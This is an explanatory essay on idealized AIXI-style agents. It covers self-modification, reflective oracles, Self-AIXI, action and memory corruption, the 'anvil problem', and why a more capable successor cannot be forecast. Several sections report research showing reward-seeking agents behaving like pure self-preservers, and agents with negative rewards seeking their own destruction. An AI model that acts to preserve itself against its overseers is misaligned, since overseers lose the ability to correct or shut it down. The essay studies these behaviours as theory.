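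It seems fair to blame AIXItl's failure in the Botworld game on the limited actions available to it. A robot with no way to move right will lose any game that requires moving right, however intelligent it is, and people can't rewrite their brains at will either. But this doesn't explain the failure in the sale of processors, where the agent can choose any of the three options and still ranks them backwards.

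### Learning about a copy of oneself

A better reply from AIXI's defenders is that its hypotheses can include a machine that looks just like it. Some programs in its hypothesis class simulate a physical world containing a robot and output what the robot's camera records. With enough evidence, AIXI could learn that the robot exists, how its arm works, and that the robot's decisions will have no effect once the arm breaks off.

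Such a program can describe a self-modification. For example, AIXI's actions might control the robot up to cycle 1,000. After that, they have no effect, and another program, the successor, controls the robot. AIXI wouldn't regard the successor as itself, but it could still choose the modification whose successor would collect the most reward.

These hypotheses are in the class, so AIXI can consider self-modification, but with serious limits. AIXI isn't computable, so the successor in such a program must be weaker than AIXI. A time-limited agent has a similar problem, because a hypothesis that simulates a successor as large as the agent will usually need more time than the agent can give it.

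The evidence also comes too late. A program with a switch at cycle 1,000 makes the same predictions as one without it until the switch happens. If describing the switch and the successor takes 50 extra bits, the program with the switch starts with about a quadrillionth of the other's weight, and that ratio stays the same until cycle 1,000. The agent has to decide about the modification before then. It could have learned the rule from an earlier switch of the same kind, but only if it could still learn afterward.

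### Doubting that one's choices matter

In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano considers what would happen if AIXI did come to believe that physics controls its body. He imagines a computer in an indestructible box, with one wire carrying signals in and another carrying signals out. The universe around it follows simple laws that the agent can work out.

Two models predict every percept perfectly. In the first, which we can call the control model, the agent's actions set the signal on the outgoing wire and the laws of physics determine everything else. In the second, the physics model, the laws of physics also determine the outgoing signal, which the computer's circuits produce. This model doesn't use the actions that AIXI gives it as input. The control model needs extra code to specify where in the universe the actions enter. Christiano estimates that this takes about 10,000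 bits, and thinks even that is optimistic. On that estimate, the physics model gets about $2^{10000}$ times as much weight.

Since the physics model ignores actions, it gives them all the same expected reward and doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. This is a problem because many other programs are longer than the physics model but shorter than the control model. In Christiano's deliberately silly example, the universe ignores the agent's actions unless it outputs one particular string of 19 bits, which brings a large reward. This program may be only a few dozen bits longer than the physics model, so it vastly outweighs the control model. The agent tries the string, nothing happens, and it moves on to the string from the next such program.

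One reader objected that for every program that rewards a string there is another that punishes it, so the two should cancel out. Christiano thinks it extremely unlikely that all these strange models would cancel. The prior doesn't guarantee that they will, since a program one bit shorter than another gets twice the weight.

A later commenter pointed out that AIXI's programs receive the actions as input, and so gain nothing by computing them. On this view, the argument applies mainly to agents that have to explain their own actions or whose actions can be corrupted. But a program still needs code to insert the actions at the right place in a simulated universe, and Christiano's argument is about that extra code. A better reason to think AIXI itself is safe is that no computable universe contains it, so no program in its class could reproduce its output. Christiano asks the reader to set this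 aside for the sake of argument. It doesn't protect an approximate agent, because such an agent is computable.

The agent's limits might instead lead it to favor the control model. The agent can't run a full simulation of a universe that includes itself, so it can't check that the physics model predicts the outgoing signal correctly. It can easily check the control model, which copies the agent's output onto the wire. If the agent assigns probability one half to each bit it can't check, the physics model loses a factor of two for each of those bits, and its lead is gone after 10,000 of them.

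Christiano doesn't want to rely on this. A sensible reasoner gives a theory some fixed chance of being exactly right even when it can't work out all the consequences, as people do when they accept that brains obey physics. An agent that can watch its own circuits will also see the causes of its output before the output appears, which leaves little for the control model to explain. If he is right, self-knowledge makes an agent of this design behave worse. It isn't clear whether an upgrade would make the problem better or worse, because a faster agent can check more of the physics model but is also a bigger computation to check.

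### Joint AIXI

If the trouble is that AIXI treats its actions only as inputs, an obvious repair is to predict them along with everything else. Wyeth recalls that he once thought this a brilliant solution. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's prediction method to the whole record $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, so each hypothesis $\nu_i$ gives probabilities to actions as well as percepts. Before predicting the next percept, the agent reweights its hypotheses by how well they predicted the history $h$ and the latest action $a_t$:

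$$w_i(h, a_t) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h\,a_t)}$$

The agent can now treat its own actions as evidence, which standard AIXI does not do. Suppose the agent thinks its chip is equally likely to be intact or damaged. With an intact chip, it presses the wrong key one time in ten, and with a damaged chip, it does so half the time. After three wrong presses in a row, the probability of damage is $0.125 / (0.125 + 0.001)$, or about 99%.

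However, joint AIXI still plans by taking a maximum over its future actions. It can be 99% sure that its chip is damaged and yet plan as if it will press the right key every time. In the futures it imagines, those correct presses count as evidence that the chip is fine.

Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a very simple environment. Wyeth and Hutter test it in one with two actions, no observations and a reward that equals the action, 1 or 0. AIXI has no difficulty here because a short program copies its input, and the probability AIXI gives to the percepts can never fall below that program's prior weight. For joint AIXI, there is an infinite sequence of actions on which the probability of the correct percepts shrinks to zero and the agent never stops making sizable errors.

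Roughly, the problem is that a hypothesis must now predict the actions to keep its weight. A program that contains the echo rule but models actions as coin tosses loses half its weight every cycle. Other programs may predict the actions better but then mispredict the percept, and an adversary who picks the actions can keep favoring those programs.

Solomonoff's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one, and normalization rescales them so that they add up to one. For example, if joint AIXI gives 0.60 to the correct percept, 0.01 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.39 to there being no further percept, normalization raises the correct percept to 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that, after normalization, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in any deterministic environment that keeps running, whatever the actions. So in the echo environment, the probability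 missing from the correct percept must have gone to there being no further percept, with hardly any going to the wrong one. The theorem doesn't cover noisy environments, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to them.

It is not known whether joint AIXI would ever do this to itself. The negative result needs an adversary to choose the actions, but a working agent would choose its own and might never produce a harmful sequence. Only an uncomputable sequence can be harmful, but joint AIXI is itself uncomputable, so this doesn't rule out its producing one. A runnable agent's actions are computable if it doesn't randomize and its environment is computable, but its hypothesis class is also smaller. For example, AIXItl's list cannot include AIXItl itself.

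In an aside, Wyeth and Hutter define a similar mixture that scores each hypothesis only on how well it predicts percepts. It gives any sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's own mixture does, up to a constant factor, so it can handle the echo. But the agent once again learns nothing about the chip from wrong key presses.

### Reflective oracles

A more thorough repair is to put the agent into its own hypothesis class. But an agent can't predict its next action just by running its own program. The copy would also have to predict its next action, so it would start another copy, and so on without end.

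A reflective oracle lets an agent reason about itself without an infinite regress of self-models. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) define it as an oracle that takes a program, an input and a number $p$, and answers whether the program's chance of giving a certain output is above $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the chance is higher and no if it is lower. If the chance is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

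The oracle needs random answers because a program can do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own chance of printing *left* is above one half, then prints *right* if the answer is yes and *left* if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never prints *left*, so the answer is wrong. If it always answers no, the program always prints *left*, so that answer is wrong too. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program prints *left* exactly half the time. The chance then equals $p$ (here one half), where the oracle may answer at random, so there is no contradiction. Wyeth and colleagues point out that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss.

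An agent can estimate the probability of an output by repeatedly asking the oracle whether that probability is above a given number. If a program prints *left* with probability 0.3, the oracle answers no for 1/2, yes for 1/4 and no for 3/8, which puts the probability between 0.25 and 0.375. Twenty questions narrow the range to about one millionth, without running the program. If the program might never print anything, the oracle divides the probability of that happening among the possible outputs.

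Researchers at MIRI constructed reflective AIXI in 2015. Its hypothesis class consists of all programs that can consult such an oracle. The agent is itself such a program, so the class includes worlds that contain it, copies of it, or other agents reasoning about it. A program in the class now produces the agent's own actions, and the problem that the adversary posed for joint AIXI no longer arises.

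Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, although they sound even less realistic than AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter note that reflective AIXI therefore has an algorithm that one can interrupt at any time for its current best answer. Researchers have shown this for AIXI itself only when it is allowed to fall slightly short of optimal performance.

### Self-AIXI

A self-model can do something about the planning problem only if the agent uses it to plan. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), designed Self-AIXI to do this. It has one Bayesian mixture, $\xi$, over environments and another, $\zeta$, over policies, which it updates by watching its own actions. After a history $h$, it takes the action $a$ with the highest value

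$$Q(h,a) = \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h a)\Big(r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \zeta(a' \mid h a e)\, Q(h a e, a')\Big)$$

where $r$ is the reward in percept $e$ and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. (This leaves out a constant factor that doesn't affect the choice.) The inner sum averages over what the agent expects itself to do next. Replacing this average with a maximum over $a'$ would turn the formula back into AIXI's planning rule. Self-AIXI optimizes only the present action and predicts the rest.

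This is enough to correct the agent's choice in the sale of processors if its self-model accurately predicts how well it will choose with half, all or twice its processors. The agent then arrives at the actual values of 5.1, 7.0 and 7.9 and buys the extra processors. It could get the prediction for half its processors by switching the other half off for a while and seeing how it does, but it can't run a similar test with processors it doesn't own.

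Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two conditions, one of which is that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. They assume such a class but don't construct one. Wyeth and colleagues construct one by using a reflective oracle for the policies, and prove a second version of the result in which the environments use the same oracle.

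The other condition, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible play after actions it doesn't take. On average, this shortfall may be only slightly larger than the shortfall after actions it does take. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it must be less than about 1.11 times as large. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in some exotic cases, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it for any combination of environments and policies.

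Wyeth describes a case in which Self-AIXI can fail. An agent on an island wants to get to another one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps in, because it assumes that it will make the best choice in the water. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives it only a 40% chance of swimming, it values jumping at 0.4 and stays on the beach. Once in the water it would swim, since swimming is worth more than drowning, but it never finds this out because it never jumps.

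An agent could avoid the problem by planning all its actions in advance, as AIXI does, but then it couldn't allow for damage that makes it act against its plans. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable. He proposes self-reflective AIXI, which combines joint AIXI's beliefs with a reflective oracle and Self-AIXI's one-step planning. He also gave a proof that such an agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep following its own decision rule, but he has since marked the proof as broken because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't normally take. The same problem occurs on the island.

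Catt and colleagues compared a computable approximation of Self-AIXI with one of AIXI, both using context trees, in five environments. The self-predicting agent did better in three and equally well in the other two. This is mild evidence that self-prediction can replace some planning in practice, but neither agent was predicting a change in its own capacity.

### Agents with unlimited computing power

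In Self-AIXI, beliefs about the agent and beliefs about its environment have separate weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) recombines them by making each hypothesis a whole universe that contains both the agent and its environment. An agent can therefore learn about similar agents by observing itself. For instance, an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can expect that if it cooperates, the copy will too.

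They prove that a prior favoring short programs always creates some link of this kind between an agent and its environment, because a universe with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe. A successor that shares most of its predecessor's code would be a similar agent, so this seems a natural way for the predecessor to form expectations about it. They replace the reflective oracle with a prediction model that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same model. They call it a Reflective Universal Inductor and prove that it exists.

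Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's space-time embedding goes furthest in treating the agent as part of its environment. In its most extreme form, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Gaining memory or losing a processor is then an ordinary change to the tape. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

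Reflective AIXI keeps more of AIXI's structure, including its unlimited computing power. A question to the oracle takes one step, however long the program in question would run, so processor speed doesn't affect how well the agent performs. In the processor example, the agent would earn the same reward at all three hardware levels and would choose between them on price alone.

Wyeth tried to reintroduce resource limits by having an AIXI-like agent send a few bits of advice to a slower reasoning engine. He concluded that an agent with AIXI's computing power is too strong for this to be interesting, and that studying approximations may be more productive. Hibbard's self-modeling agent is one design for agents with limited resources. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents reasoning about others of similar or lower intelligence, which leaves out a successor more capable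 than the agent. Wyeth and Hutter's question of how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement is still open.

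## Predicting the loss of capacity

The best-known argument that AIXI could not foresee damage to itself comes from a 2008 blog comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that AIXI and AIXItl would both sooner or later drop an anvil on their own heads to see what happens. He thought neither agent could conceive of an outside event changing how it computes. Fox's *Anvil Problem* traces this to the assumption in AIXI's formula that every later action will be the best one.

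That is a fair description of the formula, but it doesn't imply that AIXI would drop the anvil. Wyeth says he has never seen the problem argued very rigorously. We can't assume that AIXI would learn to protect itself, but that doesn't prove it would destroy itself. Hutter has always insisted to him that it wouldn't, because people long believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. Wyeth replied that people can also put electrodes in a brain, see behavior change, and conclude that thinking is physical, and he asked whether AIXI could make the same discovery. The two eventually found that they had been using different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

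### Recomputing one's own actions

AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward, but this definition determines its behavior only on histories that the policy can produce. If an electrode makes the machine press the wrong key, the history contains an action AIXI would never have taken, and the definition has to be extended to cover such histories.

The obvious extension takes the recorded actions as given and plans the best course from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a clumsy friend play a video game and then being handed the controller. The friend's bad moves reveal nothing about the rules of the game. Likewise, AIXI learns nothing about electrodes when one changes its actions. He calls it "action corruption" when a physical process replaces the action the agent computed with another.

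His off-policy variant ignores the recorded actions and works out what they should have been. Let $\pi$ be AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. From the percepts alone, the agent computes

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

starting with $a^*_1$, which depends on no percept. It then acts as AIXI would after the history made up of these intended actions and the real percepts.

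Suppose AIXI computes "left", an electrode changes this to "right", and the robot's arm moves right. Under the obvious extension, the record contains "right" followed by a camera image of the arm moving right, so AIXI sees no mismatch. The off-policy variant recomputes "left", but the image shows the arm moving right. Because the image is a percept, the mismatch is evidence about the environment, and AIXI can learn from it in the usual way.

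Wyeth proves an equivalence that makes this precise. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $f$ give the probability that each possible action $a'_i$ replaces the intended action $a_i$. Now define a new environment $\mu_f$, which receives the intended actions, scrambles them according to $f$, and passes the results to $\mu$:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\, e_{<i})$$

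From the agent's side, $\mu_f$ is a game with unreliable controls. Write $\mu^{\pi}$ for the probabilities of histories when policy $\pi$ acts in $\mu$, and $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ for the off-policy variant with its actions corrupted by $f$. The theorem is

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}, e_{1:t}) = \mu_f^{\pi}(a^*_{1:t}, e_{1:t})$$

The left side is the probability that the corrupted agent receives the percepts $e_{1:t}$ in the real environment, whatever its actual actions were. The right side is the probability that an intact AIXI receives the same percepts in $\mu_f$. The two sides are equal because the intended actions depend only on the percepts, so the corruption always starts from $a^*_i$ and both sides expand into the same sum. The two agents therefore earn the same expected reward.

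Wyeth interprets the theorem as showing that the variant deals optimally with computable corruption. "Optimally" means as well as AIXI would do in $\mu_f$, where AIXI would have to learn $f$ from experience. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will survive while it learns $f$.

The result also rests on strong assumptions. The corruption must be computable, since otherwise $\mu_f$ may lie outside AIXI's hypothesis class. The agent must recompute its intended actions correctly, so the electrode can change the machine's outputs but not this calculation. A corollary also assumes that the percepts show the actual actions unambiguously, as if the agent could see itself in a mirror. Each sequence of percepts is then consistent with only one sequence of actual actions, so the sum on the left has a single term.

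After about $t$ cycles, recomputing everything multiplies the time to reach a settled answer by about $t$, but the $\varepsilon$ version remains limit-computable. Christiano worried that the agent would stop believing its choices matter. Wyeth also thinks the exact recalculation prevents this, because physics would predict the agent's actions much less reliably than $a^*$ does.

### Learning from harmless tampering

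Suppose engineers hold a probe against the chip that drives a robot's arm. The agent considers two hypotheses. Under one, the probe corrupts actions, and the arm does something unintended in 90% of trials. Under the other, the probe has no effect, and the arm does so in 5% of trials. The corruption hypothesis takes 10 more bits to describe, so its prior weight is about a thousandth of the other's.

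Each mismatch multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.05 = 18$, or about 4.2 bits of evidence. Three mismatches provide 12.5 bits, which is more than the penalty.

| Mismatches in a row | Odds of corruption to slipping | Probability of corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 18 : 1,024 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 324 : 1,024 | 24% |
| 3 | 5,832 : 1,024 | 85% |
| 4 | 104,976 : 1,024 | 99% |

If the probe touched the chip and the arm moved as intended, the agent would lose about 3.2 bits of evidence that its actions depend on the chip. Even so, a few minutes of harmless tampering could teach the agent that they do.

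### When the record itself may be false

The recalculation starts from stored percepts, which a real machine keeps in hardware that the world can change. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring studied agents whose memory the environment can rewrite. They use the same check as Wyeth but draw a different conclusion from it. If the stored history contains an action that the agent would not have taken, given the stored observations, the history is provably counterfeit. The agent therefore can't tell from a mismatch between intended and recorded actions alone whether its action or its memory was corrupted.

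The check also misses much tampering with memory. An environment could let the agent act for ten steps, erase the last five from its memory, change the latest remaining observation, and repeat. The agent would have taken every action still in its memory, so the history passes. After a thousand steps, the agent remembers five hundred and has no evidence of the hundred alterations.

Although a trustworthy clock would expose the missing steps, Orseau and Ring argue that the environment could still fool a reward-seeking agent infinitely often. In some environments, such an agent eventually stops exploring and becomes predictable, so the environment can write a false past containing exactly the actions the agent would have chosen. They think an agent that seeks only knowledge would be harder to deceive, because no environment can keep predicting what such an agent will do. They argue for these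 claims but don't fully prove them.

All of this assumes that the agent's code stays the same. Orseau and Ring point out that if the code can change, an agent can't verify its old actions by recomputing them, because it may have been a different program at the time. This is a serious problem for an approximate agent whose capacity changes. If it has lost half its processors, it may compute a different action for last Tuesday than it computed on Tuesday, and mistake the difference for corruption. A gain in capacity can cause the same confusion, because the agent may mistake past errors caused by limited computation for corruption. The agent could keep a log of its intended actions instead of recomputing them, but the world could alter the log too.

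### From tampering to an anvil

A harmless test cannot include destroying the chip, so the agent has to extrapolate to predict what destruction would do. Suppose the probe has convinced it that interfering with the chip corrupts its actions. It could still believe either that crushing the chip with an anvil would corrupt its actions permanently, or that crushing is an exception and would leave the chip working perfectly. Both views predict the same percepts in every test so far, so the results don't favor either view.

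The prior separates these hypotheses. The physics that the agent has already learned covers crushed chips as well as probed ones, so the exception needs extra code. If it needs 8 bits, the odds are 256 to 1 in favor of permanent damage. Wyeth gives essentially this argument for why his variant would leave the anvil alone. The inference is not guaranteed, because the exception could take very little code on a peculiar choice of universal machine.

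The prediction doesn't need to be very accurate. Suppose the robot expects a reward of 0.5 in each of its remaining 1,000 cycles, and the most it could gain by dropping the anvil is a single reward of 5. If it were permanently damaged, it would lose 500. It should leave the anvil alone if it thinks the chance of permanent damage is above 1%.

The agent can also work out the consequences of being disabled in almost no time, without running a copy of itself, because a disabled agent has a very short description: nothing it computes from then on has any effect.

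Partial damage is harder for an agent to predict than a total loss of capacity, especially when the damage is random. An agent that loses half its processors becomes a smaller agent, which the original may be able to simulate in advance. But radiation that flips bits at random could turn the agent into a very strange program, which it couldn't describe exactly without knowing which bits had flipped. It could still use how often it misbehaved after earlier exposures to estimate how often it would misbehave after the next one.

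An agent that predicts a loss of capacity may still choose it. One reader of Yudkowsky's comment imagined IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as a general intelligence that values winning at chess and can rewrite only its own software. It might notice that its general abilities use scarce computing time, and turn itself into a program that can only play chess. It would knowingly give up most of its hypothesis class to get more time per move, and it would have predicted that loss accurately.

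### Death as the end of percepts

AIXI also has a built-in way to represent its own death, which the standard account of the anvil problem leaves out. Its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, because an agent that receives no further percept can do nothing more. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent values death exactly as it values entering a state where the reward is always 0.

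Whether a value of 0 for death is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Suppose an agent has ten cycles left and can either stay where it is, for a reward of 0.7 per cycle, or jump off a cliff. Staying is worth 7 and jumping is worth 0, so it stays. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying worth −3 but leaves jumping at 0, so the agent jumps. If the interaction could not end early, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the agent's choices. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and any alternative has positive value, and seeks death if rewards are negative.

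They suggest using this as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself without limit. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) consider agents that can alter what they perceive and whose code the environment can read and write. They find that, under reasonable circumstances, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to preserve its code. This makes sense because an agent that can give itself the maximum reward can only gain more by surviving longer.

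The harder problem is learning how likely death is. Suppose an agent assigns a 50% probability to an action being safe and 50% to it carrying a 10% chance of death each time. If the agent takes the action twenty times and survives, the probability of the risky hypothesis falls to about 11%, because survival is more likely if the action is safe. Its estimate of the danger falls from 5% per attempt to about 1%. If the risky hypothesis is true, the danger is still 10%, but only death could correct the estimate, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, along the path it actually takes, goes to zero even in a risky environment.

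This doesn't make AIXI jump off a cliff it has always avoided. Its experience is the same whether or not the cliff is deadly, so its belief about the danger still comes from its prior. But the same effect limits which experiments are useful. A test that either kills the agent or leaves no trace can only make it more confident, whereas the probe leaves a visible mismatch every time it works.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability means death. It may only mean that a hypothesis has stopped producing predictions, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with the agent's death. They propose treating the missing probability as complete ignorance of what comes next. The agent can then assume the worst continuation, although they don't think ignorance alone justifies such pessimism.

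Reading the end of interaction as death or as ignorance can change which action the agent chooses. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is chosen there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. If the ending is death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. If the ending is ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 per cycle, because this environment has no lower reward. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2. The two readings agree when rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward.

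It is also unclear whether AIXI would expect an anvil to end its percepts. Wyeth thinks it would under some conditions. His off-policy argument does not depend on this, since permanent action corruption is bad enough if it leads to low rewards.

### Safe experiments and pain

Wyeth's argument assumes that engineers show the agent data about the world and tamper harmlessly with its hardware before they give it powerful motors. Without this experience, the agent might drop the anvil on itself soon after it gets the motors.

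Careful exploration is not an obvious substitute for predicting the loss of capacity. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that, in every computable environment, eventually do as well as any agent could from their current position. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because however often something has failed, there is a computable environment that fits the record so far and gives the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. If destruction remains possible, one of these attempts will eventually cause it. They prove that the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to reach its own destruction, assuming only that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever.

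So Yudkowsky's prediction fits these agents well, but AIXI isn't one of them and may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. With a discount of 0.9 per cycle, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth about 0.59 per cycle, against 0.50 for never trying it. If it still gives nothing in cycle 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, and the agent gives up. This offers some protection against endless exploration, but the agent explores most at the beginning, when it knows least about dangers such as anvils.

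The paper proposes an idealized agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and it hands over control less and less often. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert but must avoid actions that would destroy or incapacitate the agent.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, objected that people are a poor precedent for an agent that protects itself by reasoning alone, because people have pain. Those who can't feel it do the equivalent of dropping an anvil on their heads, such as poking themselves in the eye for a laugh and going blind, or walking on injured feet until they need an amputation. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* places pain within a wider pattern in which a slower process, such as evolution, backs up what an individual learns. A report quoted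 in *the search for non opioid painkiller* (2025) describes a boy in Pakistan who could not feel pain. He jumped from a roof on his fourteenth birthday to show off for his friends and died soon afterward.

Wyeth replied that neither he nor Hutter had people without pain in mind. He agreed that something like pain would be wise, and that without it engineers would have to keep the agent from harming itself until it had enough background knowledge. But he expected a sufficiently smart and single-minded agent to protect itself even without pain sensors. The boy is not a clear counterexample, since he wanted to impress his friends and wasn't single-mindedly trying to stay alive. However, he knew far more about bodies and roofs than a new agent would know about its hardware, so Gwern's objection is strong for the agent's early period.

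Another participant in the exchange doubted that anyone could explain to AIXI what "its body" is. Wyeth pointed out that this is unnecessary, because engineers can wire the robot's sensors to its reward so that damage lowers the reward long before the agent understands why.

However, pain has to be wired so that carrying on is still worth more to the robot than the end of its percepts, which is worth 0. Suppose a broken arm gives the robot a reward of −0.2 in each of its last 100 cycles. Carrying on is then worth −20, so if the robot expects the anvil to end its percepts, pain gives it a reason to drop the anvil. If the broken arm instead lowers the reward per cycle from 0.5 to 0.1, the robot still has a reason to avoid injury, but carrying on is worth 10.

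## Why a more capable successor cannot be simulated in advance

An agent that expects to lose half its processors can run the smaller program it would become and see what that program does. An agent that expects an upgrade cannot always forecast what its successor will do, because the successor could run the agent's program, find out what it forecasts, and still have time to do something else.

### A successor that does the opposite

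Suppose an agent has a billion computing steps for each decision, and its successor will have a hundred billion. Before the upgrade, the agent writes down a forecast of whether the successor will go left or right, and an examiner seals it in an envelope. After the successor acts, the examiner opens the envelope and gives a reward of 1 if the forecast was wrong and 0 if it was right.

The successor still has a copy of the old program, including the routine $F$ that produced the forecast. Given a history $h$, it can run $F$ on $h$ and do the opposite:

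$$S(h) = \begin{cases} \text{right} & \text{if } F(h) = \text{left} \\ \text{left} & \text{if } F(h) = \text{right} \end{cases}$$

If imitating one step of the old program takes ten steps, the successor needs at most about ten billion steps to do this, well within its limit. Every definite forecast is therefore wrong, whatever the history.

Reading the successor's source code doesn't help the agent, because it would have to run $S$ to find out what $S$ does, and $S$ begins by running $F$, which would itself be running $S$. The agent uses up its billion steps before it gets an answer. It also can't work out a forecast and then reverse it, because the successor copies the whole routine, including the reversal. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, gave the same reply to people who suggested reversing a prediction about a human.

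Assigning probabilities to the successor's actions doesn't help the agent either, because the successor can calculate the same probabilities and take whichever action the agent considers less likely. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018) shows that a forecaster countered in this way does no better than random guessing.

The successor, however, can easily predict its predecessor. If the examiner asked what the predecessor would have done, the successor could run the old program and answer correctly every time.

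The agent can be sure that its successor will collect the reward, even though it doesn't know which actions the successor will take.

### The time hierarchy theorem

The envelope game shows only that one particular forecaster fails. A program that only prints "left" might be right where the agent is wrong, so other programs with a small budget might still give the correct answer. A stronger result comes from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 and which means, informally, that a computer with more time can solve more problems.

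The proof uses a diagonal argument. Imagine a list of every program that answers yes or no within some time limit, and a numbered list of problems. The top left corner of the resulting table might look like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Program 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Program 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

Reversing the answers on the diagonal gives a new rule, whose answers are no, yes, no, and so on. This rule disagrees with program 1 on problem 1, with program 2 on problem 2, and with every other program on the problem that shares its number. Since the list contains every program that finishes within the time limit, no program can follow the rule within that limit. A program with more time can follow it by running each program on its own problem up to the limit and reversing the answer. For problem 3, for example, it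 runs program 3.

A Turing machine is the standard abstract model of a computer. For any ordinary time limit $f(n)$, where $n$ is the length of the input, there is a yes-or-no problem that some Turing machine can solve in time proportional to $f(n)\log f(n)$, but that none can solve in time that grows more slowly than $f(n)$. The factor of $\log f(n)$ allows for the extra time a Turing machine needs to run another program while counting its steps. On some models closer to real computers, a constant factor is enough.

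A time limit is "ordinary" here if a machine can measure it out by running for exactly that many steps. The theorem fails without this condition. For some peculiar limits, even an enormous increase in time allows no new problem to be solved (the gap theorem). A designer is unlikely to choose one of these limits for an agent.

If a successor's action depends on the reversed rule, no program with the predecessor's time limit can forecast all of the successor's actions. However, the theorem guarantees only that each such program makes mistakes somewhere, not that the mistakes are common or occur in situations the agent cares about.

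### A larger forecaster would succeed

The argument does not prove that the successor is inherently unpredictable, though it is easily mistaken for such a proof. The philosopher Michael Scriven made a claim of that kind about people in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. He imagined someone determined to avoid prediction who works out what a predictor will say and then does something else, and he concluded that even an ideal predictor would fail.

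In 1965, Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven's argument assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. The predictor needs enough computing power to work out everything the avoider will do, including the avoider's calculation of the prediction, and the avoider needs enough to repeat everything the predictor does. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could finish, since the more computing power one has, the more the other needs. The prediction is right if only the predictor finishes, but the predictor has to guess if only the avoider does.

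Some avoider can escape any given predictor, but a larger predictor can still predict that avoider, as it can any other. An avoider could escape every predictor only if it could calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson didn't accept as possible even in principle.

The same reasoning applies to the envelope game. The successor has a hundred billion steps, so an agent that uses a trillion steps for its forecast can simulate the successor to the end, again assuming that simulating a step takes ten steps. It would see the successor start copying the forecasting routine, run out of time, and fall back on some default action. A trillion steps is as much computing as this agent uses for a thousand of its own decisions. If it has that much time before the upgrade, it can forecast one of its successor's decisions, but it can't keep up with a successor that makes such decisions one after another.

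### Searching four moves deep or six

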